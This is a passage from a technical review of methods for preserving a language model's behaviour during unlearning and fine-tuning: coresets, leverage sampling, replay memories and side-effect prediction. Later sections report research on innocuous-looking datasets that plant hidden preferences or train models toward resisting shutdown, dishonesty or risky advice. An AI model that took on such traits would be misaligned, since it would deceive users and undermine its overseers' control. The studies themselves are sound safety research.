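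Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tested three ways of choosing a small retain set for unlearning. The first chose the examples whose text embeddings were least similar to the forget set. The second chose those whose gradients were most nearly opposite to the forget set's. The third, GRACE, spread the set across the pool by removing the forget direction from every gradient, grouping the results into 10 or 20 clusters and taking ten representative examples from each. GRACE preserved the most ability in six of eight combinations of model and unlearning method. The largest gain was with GradDiff on Llama 3.1 8B, where GRACE had a utility score of 0.46, compared with 0.30 for opposite gradients and 0.21 for dissimilar embeddings.

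Most of the other gains were smaller than the reported standard deviations. The three methods also selected different forget sets, which accounted for 0.02 to 0.03 of the utility score in one test. Both of the other methods were designed to exclude examples close to the target, where damage is often worst, so GRACE may have scored higher because it included some of them. The study didn't compare GRACE with random selection, which would have been a fairer test of even spreading.

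### Farthest-first anchors in RA²

*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses farthest-first selection inside an unlearning method. It collects activations from ordinary Wikipedia text at one layer and selects 5,000 of them as anchors. During training, it pulls each activation on dangerous text towards the three nearest anchors, whereas many methods push these activations away from their old values without controlling where they end up. A second loss term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values at the next layer.

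The aim is to protect harmless questions that appear near dangerous material. Ling and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then asked it MMLU questions in three forms: alone, with one answer option replaced by a dangerous term, and after a question about hazardous knowledge. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs, and random guessing would score 25%.

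| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU alone | Altered option | After a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

All three methods removed most of the hazardous knowledge and left ordinary MMLU scores almost unchanged. But after a hazardous question, RMU and RMU-LAT reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance, while RA² preserved much more of it. In one example, the model was asked which pigment makes plants green, with a preface mentioning a biosecurity review. The RMU model produced nonsense, while the RA² model still answered chlorophyll. On Qwen3-8B, RA² scored 50.6% after a hazardous question, compared with 44.5% for RMU and 73.0% before unlearning.

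Farthest-first selection may have had little to do with this. When Ling and colleagues replaced it with random initialisation, or replaced the weighted pull towards several anchors with a hard assignment to one, no metric changed by more than 1.5 points. But the method chose its 5,000 anchors from a pool of only 5,268 activations. If the random version drew from the same pool, the two sets shared about 95% of their anchors, so the comparison hardly tested the selection rule. The anchors also moved during training, which would have reduced any remaining difference.

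The number of anchors did matter near the target. As reported earlier, accuracy after a hazardous question dropped by almost five points between 5,000 and 512 anchors, and a run with 2,000 anchors fell in between, at 39.4%. The standard deviation over the ten main runs was only 0.6 points, so the decline is probably real. The 42.1% reported earlier for "a single anchor" does not contradict it, because that run kept all 5,000 anchors but pulled each activation towards only the nearest one. With fewer anchors, the nearest is usually farther away, so the decline is the kind of loss that a larger covering radius would produce. Comparing random and farthest-first selection at 512 anchors would test the rule properly.

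Ling and colleagues also reduced the ordinary text itself, from 500 examples to 25, while showing the model the same total number of examples.

| Distinct examples | MMLU alone | After a hazardous question | After a "biosecurity risk" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 41.8 | 56.3 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 51.8 | 48.4 |

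MMLU did not fall steadily, and accuracy after a hazardous question rose by ten points. That rise may not be an improvement, because a model that had forgotten less would also score higher (the original model scored 55.9%), and Ling and colleagues give no forgetting scores for these runs. The score in the last column fell by about eight points, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 64 questions, so the fall amounts to five answers.

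These results suggest that 25 passages of Wikipedia can preserve performance on a broad multiple-choice test, but they don't show that 25 passages cover rare behaviours. MMLU includes no Welsh writing and no questions that a model should decline to answer, and it had already failed to detect most of the damage that RMU did near the target. The experiment also didn't compare an evenly spread set of 25 with a random one. Even a well-spread set of Wikipedia passages would cover only behaviours that resemble Wikipedia. *Replay on Demand* (2026) notes the same limit for a method that chooses its replay data during training.

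## What do coresets preserve, and what can they miss?

A space-filling design limits how far any behaviour in the pool is from a selected one. A coreset is instead a small weighted set meant to reproduce the total damage over the whole pool. Computer scientists developed coresets to speed up calculations on large datasets.

Let $c(x; D)$ be the cost of an update $D$ on behaviour $x$, in any measure of damage that is never negative. A strong coreset is a subset $S$ of the pool, with a positive weight $u(s)$ for each member, such that for every permitted update

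$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{x} c(x;D) \;\le\; \sum_{s\in S} u(s)\,c(s;D) \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\sum_{x} c(x;D).$$

*On Coresets for Logistic Regression* (Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues, 2018) defines a coreset, for one particular loss function, as a weighted set whose total loss is always within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pool's total. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the weighted total is within 10% of the pool's.

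A strong coreset's guarantee has to cover every update because the choice of update depends on the set. A random sample would usually give a fair estimate of the average damage from one update fixed in advance. But penalising damage on the set steers training towards updates that spare it, and some of those updates may do most of their damage elsewhere. With a strong coreset, the estimate of total damage stays close to the true total for whichever update training produces.

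Many sets called coresets are not strong coresets, even if they look representative or train one model well. A weak coreset only requires that the best solution for the subset be nearly best for the full data. *Ridge Leverage Score Sampling for $\ell_p$ Subspace Approximation* (2024) treats strong and weak coresets as separate problems. Borsos, Mutný and Krause (2020), in *Coresets via Bilevel Optimization for Continual Learning and Streaming*, point out that continual learning researchers often use the word for whatever examples a replay memory holds. UPCORE, which prunes outliers from a forget set, also uses the term loosely.

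### Leverage scores

To first order, the squared damage to behaviour $x$ is $(g(x)\cdot D)^2$. The total over the pool is $D^{\top} A D$, where $A$ is the sum of $g(x)g(x)^{\top}$ over all the behaviours. The leverage score of behaviour $b$ is

$$\ell(b) = g(b)^{\top} A^{-1} g(b).$$

*Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for $\ell_p$ Subspace Approximation* (2026) gives this formula and notes that the scores add up to the number of dimensions the gradients span, here $d$. The Cauchy–Schwarz step behind the D-optimal bound, with $A$ in place of $M$, shows what a score means:

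$$(g(b)\cdot D)^2 \le \ell(b)\; D^{\top} A D.$$

One behaviour's squared damage is therefore at most its leverage times the pool's total squared damage. The update $D = A^{-1}g(b)$ reaches this limit, so leverage is the largest share of the total that can fall on that behaviour under any update. Leverage never exceeds 1, and a leverage of 1 means that some update damages this behaviour and no other in the pool.

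With a strong coreset, the developer can apply the inequality without measuring the whole pool. The pool's total is at most the weighted total on the set divided by $1-\varepsilon$, and multiplying this bound by $\ell(b)$ gives an upper limit for $b$.

### Sampling by leverage

The textbook *Sketching as a Tool for Numerical Linear Algebra* (2014) describes the standard way to build such a set:

1. Compute every behaviour's leverage and divide it by $d$, which gives probabilities $p(x)$ that add up to one.
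2. Draw $s$ behaviours at random with these probabilities, returning each to the pool after its draw.
3. Give each draw the weight $1/(s\,p(x))$.

Behaviour $x$ is drawn $s\,p(x)$ times on average, so the weights make it count once in expectation. The probabilities also stop any one draw from dominating by capping its weighted squared damage at $d/s$ of the pool's total, whatever the behaviour or update.

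The book's theorem requires more than $144\,d\ln(2d/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ draws to give a strong coreset with probability $1-\delta$, but the inequality used in its proof needs only about $2d(1+\varepsilon/3)\ln(2d/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. *Sparse Sums of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2011) reports that Batson, Spielman and Srivastava removed the logarithm with a deterministic algorithm. Their result, which they stated for networks in *Twice-Ramanujan Sparsifiers* (2008), works out at about 14 behaviours per dimension when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

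An exact coreset also exists. The matrix $A$ has $d(d+1)/2$ independent entries, so by Carathéodory's theorem, that many weighted behaviours are enough to reproduce it exactly. The table compares the three coreset sizes, assuming a 50% error tolerance for the approximate methods and a 1% chance of failure for leverage sampling.

| Dimensions | Leverage sampling | Deterministic algorithm | Exact coreset |
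|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 709 | 140 | 55 |
| 100 | 9,243 | 1,393 | 5,050 |
| 1,000 | 113,924 | 13,929 | 500,500 |

None of these sizes depends on the size of the pool, which makes coresets attractive when the pool holds millions of prompts. For a pool of 10,000 prompts in 100 dimensions, though, leverage sampling would need almost 10,000 draws. These sizes are sufficient, but smaller sets may also work. If the raw gradients of 10,000 prompts are linearly independent, every prompt has leverage 1 and no smaller set can be a strong coreset. In that case, the developer has to reduce the dimensions before choosing a coreset, as with D-optimal design.

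A developer can check any weighted set, however it was chosen. Let $B$ be the weighted sum of $g(s)g(s)^{\top}$ over the set. The smallest and largest eigenvalues of $A^{-1/2}BA^{-1/2}$ are the lowest and highest ratios of the set's total to the pool's total over all updates. The lowest ratio matters most for preservation, because if it is zero, some update damages the pool without affecting the set. A high ratio only makes the constraint stricter than necessary.

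### A behaviour with a direction of its own

Suppose 9,999 of the 10,000 behaviours in a pool have the gradient (1, 0), and one, perhaps writing in Welsh, has the gradient (0, 1). A uniform sample of 200 has a 98% chance of missing the Welsh behaviour, and reweighting can't fix that. If the sample misses it, the update (0, 1) raises the loss on Welsh by 1 without changing the loss on any sampled behaviour.

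Even the 2% of samples that include the Welsh example are poor coresets. Each of the 200 sampled examples would normally get a weight of 50, so the sample would overstate the damage to Welsh by a factor of 50.

The matrix $A$ has 9,999 and 1 on its diagonal, so Welsh has a leverage of 1 and every other behaviour has a leverage of about 0.0001. Leverage sampling picks Welsh in half of its draws on average, so a sample of ten draws would miss it about one time in a thousand. A sample of 200 draws would include Welsh about 100 times with a weight of 0.01 each, giving it a total weight of about 1, which is the correct value.

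*Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (2014) confirms that uniform sampling loses critical information in many natural cases. But the paper also shows that a uniform sample approximates a large part of the data well enough to help choose a better sample. A developer with a very large pool can estimate leverage from a first uniform sample, then use those estimates to draw the next one.

Leverage measures how unusual a behaviour is, not how much it matters. If the pool held four Welsh prompts with the same gradient, each would have a leverage of only 0.25. A lone gradient of (0, 0.001) still has a leverage of 1, although only an enormous update could harm that behaviour. This is because the coreset condition is relative, so it must hold even for updates whose total damage is tiny.

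Ridge leverage scores reduce this problem by adding $\lambda I$ to $A$ before inverting it. With $\lambda = 1$, the score of a lone gradient falls to 0.5 if its length is 1, and to about one in a million if its length is 0.001. But a garbled prompt with a long gradient would still score highly.

### Severe damage can vanish in a total

Even a very good coreset can leave out the behaviours that an edit damages most. Suppose all 10,000 gradients point the same way, but ten of them are ten times as long as the rest. An update that raises the loss by 0.1 on the ordinary behaviours raises it by 1.0 on those ten. As in the first section's example, the average loss barely reflects the damage. It rises by 0.101, compared with 0.100 without those ten.

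In squared terms, the ten behaviours contribute 10 to a total of 109.9, or 9.1%. Their share is the same for every update because all the gradients are parallel. A coreset with an allowed error of 10% can therefore omit all ten and consist of one ordinary behaviour with a weight of 9,990.

The problem here comes from adding up the damage, so testing the whole pool would not fix it. The leverage bound does reveal it, but only if the developer computes the bound for individual behaviours instead of relying on the total alone. Each of the ten behaviours has a leverage of about 0.0091, and multiplying that by the total of 109.9 gives a bound of 1.0 on its squared damage.

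Squaring at least stops gains from cancelling losses. In one experiment in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, a model trained on medical questions got 3.56% of the questions on four other tasks wrong after previously getting them right. It also got 3.61% right that it had previously got wrong, so its average accuracy rose by 0.05 points.

### From leverage to D-optimal weights

If the developer cares about the largest damage, a different weighting is needed. Lewis weights connect the two aims. *A near-optimal algorithm for approximating the John Ellipsoid* (2019) defines them, for a number $p$, as the weights $w(x)$ that satisfy

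$$g(x)^{\top}\Big(\sum_y w(y)^{1-2/p}\,g(y)g(y)^{\top}\Big)^{-1}g(x) = w(x)^{2/p}.$$

At $p = 2$ the weights inside the sum disappear and $w(x)$ is ordinary leverage, which suits squared damage. Larger values of $p$ suit measures of damage that depend more on the worst cases. In the limit of large $p$, the left-hand side equals 1 for every behaviour with positive weight. Dividing the weights by $d$ turns this into $v(x) = d$, the condition in the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, so the result is a D-optimal design.

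*Beyond Averaging in John Ellipsoid Approximation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes these equivalences as classical. The D-optimal weights determine both the smallest ellipsoid around the gradients and the John ellipsoid, which is the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a given region. Here the region contains every update that changes no loss in the pool by more than 1.

Li and colleagues also discuss a simple algorithm from 1976 that connects leverage weights to D-optimal weights. It starts with equal weights and repeatedly multiplies each one by $v(x)/d$. After one step, the weights are exactly the leverage sampling probabilities. With more steps, they approach a D-optimal design. In the example with ten long gradients, those ten start with 0.1% of the total weight and have 9.1%, 90.9% and 99.9% after one, two and three steps. The D-optimal design puts all its weight on them, and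 keeping any one of them within 0.01 keeps every ordinary behaviour within 0.001.

*New Subset Selection Algorithms for Low Rank Approximation* (2023) samples in proportion to such weights to control the largest loss, using a number of examples proportional to $d\log d/\varepsilon^2$ for a fixed chance of failure. Sampling is quick, but at 100 dimensions, random draws from the exact D-optimal weights could need over 9,000 behaviours to guarantee the damage factor that an approximate D-optimal design achieves with at most 626.

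### Costs that are not squared

Leverage works because first-order damage is linear in the update. For other costs, the general tool is sensitivity, which is the largest share of the total cost that one behaviour can have under any permitted update:

$$\varsigma(b) = \sup_{D}\; \frac{c(b;D)}{\sum_x c(x;D)}.$$

For squared first-order damage, sensitivity equals leverage. The sampling procedure is the same as for leverage scores, but uses sensitivities instead. The number of draws grows with the sum of the sensitivities and with the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the family of cost functions is.

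Finding exact sensitivities can be as hard as solving the original problem. Munteanu and colleagues explain that upper bounds also work, but loose bounds have a larger sum and so require more draws.

For some costs, no small coreset exists. Munteanu and colleagues studied logistic regression, which classifies points into two groups. Each point costs $\ln(1+e^z)$, where $z$ is a linear function of the parameters and is positive when the model misclassifies the point. They proved that, even with two features, some datasets of $n$ points have no coreset smaller than $n/\log n$, up to a constant factor. Relaxing $\varepsilon$ or allowing a fixed additive error doesn't remove this limit. With squared costs and two features, six weighted points are always enough.

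The proof places points along an arc of a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so some choice of parameters gives that point a high loss and all the others almost none. No point can stand in for another, so a summary that worked for every choice of parameters would have to store nearly the whole dataset.

This matters for language models because their prediction loss is logistic loss extended to many possible outcomes. In principle, a large update could raise the loss on one behaviour and leave every other loss near zero. The squared approximation does not capture this case because it is accurate only for small updates.

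Limiting the update makes coresets possible again. *Coresets for Scalable Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2016) builds them for parameters inside a ball of fixed radius and shows that some such limit is necessary. *A Coreset Learning Reality Check* (2023) reports that even uniform sampling is nearly optimal with enough regularisation (a penalty on large parameters). Capping the size of an edit, which accounted for much of AlphaEdit's success, should help a preservation set in the same way.

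The other route is to assume that the data are well behaved. Munteanu and colleagues introduced a measure, $\mu$, for this. For each choice of parameters, they divide the sum of the positive values of $z$ by the total size of the negative ones, and $\mu$ is the largest such ratio. It is infinite if a line separates the two groups perfectly, and large if one group greatly outnumbers the other. The size of their first coreset grows roughly with $\mu\sqrt{n}$.

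Later work improved on this with a construction that needs about $d\mu^2/\varepsilon^2$ points, whatever the size of the dataset, as cited in *Feature Space Sketching for Logistic Regression* (2023). In *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss*, Dexter, Drineas and Khanna (2024) proved that any summary needs memory of order $d/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, when $\mu$ is small, so existing coresets are close to the best possible in that case. They also showed how to compute $\mu$ efficiently, which Munteanu and colleagues had conjectured to be hard.

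On real data, random sampling often does better than these worst cases suggest. *A Coreset Learning Reality Check* found it competitive for logistic regression even with very weak regularisation. *Coresets for $k$-Means* (2026) found it comparable to importance sampling for clustering forest and census data. The two methods were also equally accurate on that paper's taxi-journey dataset, where choosing 500 points took 0.03 milliseconds with random sampling and 2,160 milliseconds with sensitivity-based importance sampling.

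The exceptions look like the Welsh example. Munteanu and colleagues tested their sampling method on three datasets, and it beat uniform sampling on all three. The gap was widest on records of network intrusions, where they estimated $\mu$ at 35, compared with 4.4 and 1.9 for the others. Uniform sampling's error there stayed above 15%, while their method's error soon fell below 4%. A developer can get some warning of which case applies from the pool's leverage scores. If they are all close to the average, uniform sampling is nearly the same as leverage sampling.

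### Replay memories in continual learning

The closest practical analogue of a preservation coreset is the replay memory of a model that learns a series of tasks. Borsos and colleagues chose its contents by solving two nested problems. The inner problem trains a model on a weighted subset, and the outer one adjusts the subset so that this model does well on the full data. Their algorithm starts from a random example and repeatedly adds the one that would reduce the full-data loss fastest. To save time, it uses a simpler model in place of the neural network.

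They tested it on handwritten digits and on small photographs, with memories of 100 and 200 images. The figures are average accuracies over all tasks, in per cent.

| Selection | Digits with shuffled pixels | Digits, two classes at a time | Photographs, two classes at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 78.5 | 92.8 | 36.2 |
| Even spread (k-centre) | 78.6 | 93.8 | 36.9 |
| Hardest examples | 76.8 | 89.6 | 28.1 |
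| Borsos and colleagues | 79.3 | 95.9 | 37.6 |

The gain over random choice is clear only in the middle column. On the photographs, it is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. In a data stream where one task had ten times as many examples as each of the others, the coreset scored 92.3% on digits, against 80.6% for uniform sampling. But random sampling balanced across classes scored 89.7%, so balancing alone produced most of the improvement.

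The formal guarantee covers much less than the experiments do. Borsos and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the best possible weights if the whole selection problem is convex. For neural networks it generally isn't, and they call the method a heuristic when it isn't. Even the convex result applies only to the model trained on the subset, so it doesn't limit the damage from every possible update.

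In recent comparisons, much of the gain is also attributed to balancing the classes. In *CARES*, Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026) selected a replay memory of 100 images while a model learned 100 classes in 20 tasks. CARES gives each class an equal quota. Within each class, it uses a separate pretrained network to choose images that cover the others well, avoiding both isolated and redundant ones. The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, with parts of the method removed.

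| Selection | Balanced data | Imbalanced data | Some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 59.0 | 44.7 | 58.8 |
| Random with class quotas | 59.5 | 52.9 | 59.4 |
| Coverage without quotas | 59.8 | 46.3 | 61.4 |
| Coverage with quotas | 60.0 | 55.1 | 61.4 |
| CARES | 61.5 | 54.9 | 62.1 |

On imbalanced data, quotas account for 8.2 of the 10.2 points that CARES gained over uniform sampling. This is encouraging for a developer who can sort a pool into categories, because quotas take no compute, but they can't protect a behaviour that has no category.

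Final accuracy also differs from preservation. Shanbhag and colleagues separately measured forgetting, the drop from each task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy. Forgetting was higher with CARES than with uniform sampling in four of six comparisons, including all three on the dataset in the table. The measure varied a lot between runs, and a model that learns more has more to forget, but these results still don't show that coverage reduces damage.

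The same study includes a baseline called Greedy Coreset, apparently the method of Borsos and colleagues. It scored within a point of uniform sampling on this dataset and nearly four points below it on a harder imbalanced one. *Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical Priors* (2026) reports better results for careful selection. Its method matched Greedy Coreset on digits and beat every alternative, including uniform sampling, on two harder image benchmarks.

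Some of the evidence comes from ordinary training, where a model learns only from the selected subset. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared 11 selection methods on image classification, counting the time spent on selection. At all 16 budgets, either some form of random sampling or training on the full data did best, partly because most selectors must scan the whole dataset before training can begin. That time matters less for preservation, since a developer can reuse the set for many interventions.

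Herding, a method that matches the average features of the data, would have lost at every time budget even if selecting the examples had taken no time. At a fixed small size, though, it led on one dataset by more than three points. Keeping the examples that looked hardest early in training was the worst choice. With 5% of one dataset, this gave 15% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 56%.

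According to the survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), random choice is hard to beat because large datasets contain many near-duplicates, so a random subset covers most of their content. The survey adds that random choice tends to fall behind when the subset is less than a tenth of the data. Preservation sets are often much smaller than that, and the unlisted behaviours at issue are those without near-duplicates.

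*Self-Preservation in Language Models* compared informed and random choices of whole tasks to replay. Before a model trained on medical questions, two of four older tasks were chosen, either by the model itself or at random, and a frozen copy of the model generated the replay examples. When the model with 4 billion parameters chose using information about the new task, it kept 95.7% of its correct answers on four other tasks, compared with 92.9% for random choice and 96.0% for replaying all four older tasks. Informed choice made no difference at 1.7 billion parameters and was 0.8 points worse than random choice at 0.6 billion. The same size of model chose the tasks, generated the replay examples and learned from them, so the experiment can't show whether the smaller models chose badly or made poor use of a good choice.

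## Can unlisted damage be predicted or discovered?

Optimal design, even coverage and coresets all choose from a candidate pool, so they don't help with behaviours the pool lacks. A developer has to search for those separately. To predict damage before an intervention, the developer can rank the pool's examples by how likely they are to be damaged, or study the training data for signs of unlisted changes. After the intervention, the developer can compare the old and new models. Ranking is the easiest to check, because the developer can measure every example afterwards, but it can't reveal a new kind of damage.

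### Filling in a table of forgotten examples

In the 2024 study that found almost no link between similarity and forgetting, Jin and Ren predicted forgetting better without using the texts' content. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and measured how much each run raised the loss on each of 141,876 documents from the model's pretraining data. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document.

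The table had a simple structure. Let $z_{ij}$ be the rise in loss on document $j$ after training on task $i$. A table of rank $r$ has the form

$$z_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_{ik}\, b_{jk}.$$

With $r = 1$, the formula gives each task one number for how much damage it does and each document one number for how fragile it is, so the same documents are damaged most whatever the model learns. The formula explained more than half of the variation with $r = 1$ and about 69% or more with $r = 3$.

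A low rank makes it possible to fill in missing entries. Suppose the rank is 1 and earlier runs raised the loss on three documents in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. If a new task raises the loss on the first document by 0.03, the losses on the other two should rise by 0.06 and 0.12, and the developer needn't test them. Jin and Ren used rank 5 for their predictions, which means a new task has five unknown numbers. They estimated these from 30 randomly chosen examples and predicted the remaining entries. The 30 measurements need a model that has already had at least some training on the new task, so this is not quite a forecast.

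One test measured how well different methods could predict which questions an instruction-tuned OLMo model would start to get wrong. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that the model forgot) with recall (the share of forgotten examples that were flagged). Filling in the table scored 58.2, against 6.4 for random guessing. But a simpler model, which adds one number for the task to one for the example, scored 55.8, so most of the success came from identifying which examples are fragile in general. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, every method scored between 42 and 45.

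Jin and Ren then replayed the examples with the highest predicted forgetting. They added a batch of eight every 32 training steps, or about 3% of the training data. In most of their setups, the loss on 10,000 documents that they never replayed rose significantly less than with random replay. The benefit did not clearly extend to practical skills. After fine-tuning on four new tasks, OLMo-7B-Instruct's average score for following instructions fell from 39.9 to 21.0 both without replay and with random replay, and to 21.1 with predicted replay.

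The structure was also weaker in newer models. Across 19 tasks, three components explained more than 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% for OLMo-2. All of these models are now old, so a developer would have to build a new table to know whether the method still works on current models.

### Cheaper ways to rank the risk

The skills that post-training improved most may be the ones most at risk from later fine-tuning. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured skills before and after post-training, then fine-tuned the models on new knowledge. The improvement from post-training and the damage from later fine-tuning had a correlation of about 0.9. Instruction following fell by roughly 8 to 15 points, while MMLU and GPQA scores hardly changed.

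The same pattern appears in individual examples. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) further trained an instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B on 52 million tokens from the ChemPile dataset, then measured its loss on 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction tuning. The model forgot only about a quarter as much on examples that the base model had already predicted well. This held even among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well.

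If skills learned late are the fragile ones, that may help explain why MMLU so often misses damage. A developer could rank the whole pool by this rule using two measurements that take little compute, one on the base model and one on the tuned model. However, the rule does not predict which intervention will do the harm, and neither experiment involved safety training.

Activation steering provides a wider test. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had a language model score 67 behaviours each time. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. The effects had only about five effective dimensions,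 which is few enough to make optimal design practical.

As in Jin and Ren's table, the size of an effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected. Its direction was harder to predict. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity can predict both results, because the similarity between two behaviours is the same whichever one is steered. The best such measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

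Ong and colleagues estimated how a steering vector would change activations a few layers later, using only text from the unsteered model. Simple classifiers then converted the estimate into a prediction for each behaviour. The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as important. These predictions are useful for deciding what to test first, but the method may work less well for fine-tuning, which changes many layers over many steps.

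Su and Zhang's bound on forgetting, described in the first section, certified fewer than a quarter of the facts as safe. In a simpler test, a fact passed if the change in its sensitivity to updates during a trial run was smaller than its distance from being forgotten. This test passed 31% of the facts, and the models forgot none of them in any test run. The models also retained most of the facts that failed.

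The measurements also took a median of 38 times as much computation as one short fine-tuning run. They make sense for a developer who plans to repeat the same update many times, but anyone planning a single run would do better to carry it out and test the result.

### Predicting changes from the training data

Some training data change a model in ways that someone reading the data would not expect. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A preservation set built only around code would miss this change.

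Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such changes without training the model. Their method runs every training example through the unmodified model, records the activations at the last token and averages them. It then adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions. If this changes the answers, training on the data may change them too.

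The test used data that carried hidden preferences, such as for pandas or Ronald Reagan. People and language models had filtered out every example that seemed related to the preference. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in what remained. The table shows the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the preferred item when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
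|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions were close. The third had the right direction but predicted almost none of the effect, and the fourth had the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the preference for New York, so its decline probably had little to do with the hidden preference. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted that the model would choose pandas 23.20% of the time, but after training it chose them 63.40% of the time.

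The method overestimated a different risk, that fine-tuning on harmless instructions would make a model give more unsafe answers. Fine-tuning on instructions that didn't mention safety raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 44.9%, against a prediction of 52.1%. A similar dataset that did discuss safety raised the rate to 41.9%, against a prediction of 47.3%. The predictions did rank the two datasets correctly.

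Even the close predictions are weaker evidence than they look. The result depends on what multiple of the average is added, and Wang and colleagues reported the best result from multiples between 0 and 8. A developer couldn't choose the multiple that way without already knowing the outcome. The developer also has to know what to ask. Asking for a favourite animal can reveal a preference for pandas, but nobody would ask without some reason to suspect one. The method is a quick way to check a suspicion, taking 449 seconds for the panda data compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

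### Datasets built to surprise

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test a prediction method properly. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for more. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They then searched for ordinary-looking datasets of about 150 questions and answers that would produce each one.

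In one of the four search methods, a language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another step turns each description into questions and answers. The search fine-tunes the small model Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset, then scores the dataset on how often the behaviour appears, how natural the data look and how badly language models predict the effect. A language model makes small edits to the best descriptions, and the cycle repeats. A second method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite ordinary answers so that they push towards the behaviour. The other two methods use a "teacher" model that has been told to have the trait. In one, the teacher writes innocent-looking answers, and in the other it picks them from an existing dataset.

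The searches produced 9,119 candidate datasets. A stronger judge not used in the searches rechecked the fine-tuned models' answers, and 6,575 datasets passed. One of these consists of everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

Ye and colleagues then tested how well readers of the data could predict the effect:

- Three versions of GPT-5.6 each chose from a list that included the right behaviour. All three missed it for 20% of the datasets.
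- Claude Opus 4.8 had no list and made four guesses. None of the four matched for 19%.
- Machine-learning researchers named a behaviour that the dataset really produced in 63% of trials, where random guessing would have scored 50%. The best language model scored 86% on the same datasets.

Guessing scores as high as 50% because most of the datasets produced several of the eight behaviours, which also makes the 86% less impressive. The model named the behaviour that the dataset was built for in only 57% of trials, and when it didn't, it usually answered "resisting shutdown". Since 67% of the datasets in this test produced that behaviour, someone who always answered "resisting shutdown" would have scored about 67%, slightly better than the researchers.

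The miss rates of 19% and 20% don't apply to ordinary training data, because the search favoured datasets that were hard to predict. A guess was also counted as wrong if it named a real effect other than the intended one. The results still show that strong models can read carefully and miss a real effect, even when they are given a list that includes it.

A trial run on a small model may give a better warning. Of the datasets found with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 82% had the same effect on a model eight times larger, and 72% affected all five of the other models tested. Among the datasets that all three versions of GPT-5.6 had missed, 53% affected all five. Because these datasets were found with the small model, the results don't show how often a large model's side effect would be visible in a small one. Some effects also did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

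Real training data have caused the same problem. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic found after deployment that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

### Comparing the two models' answers

Once the new model exists, the developer can give both models the same prompts and look for any consistent difference. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had language models do most of this work:

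1. Collect both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts.
2. Ask a language model to describe how each pair of answers differs.
3. Group similar descriptions and summarise each group as a claim, such as "the new model gives riskier advice".
4. Test each claim on 500 new prompts.

The last step measures each claim's frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the claimed behaviour appears more in one model than in the other. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the difference is in the claimed direction. A claim with an accuracy near 50% is no better than chance.

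They tried the method on a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. It detected the harmful advice with 100% accuracy, but at a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). It also detected that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, down from 496, a change that a preservation set of short factual questions could easily miss.

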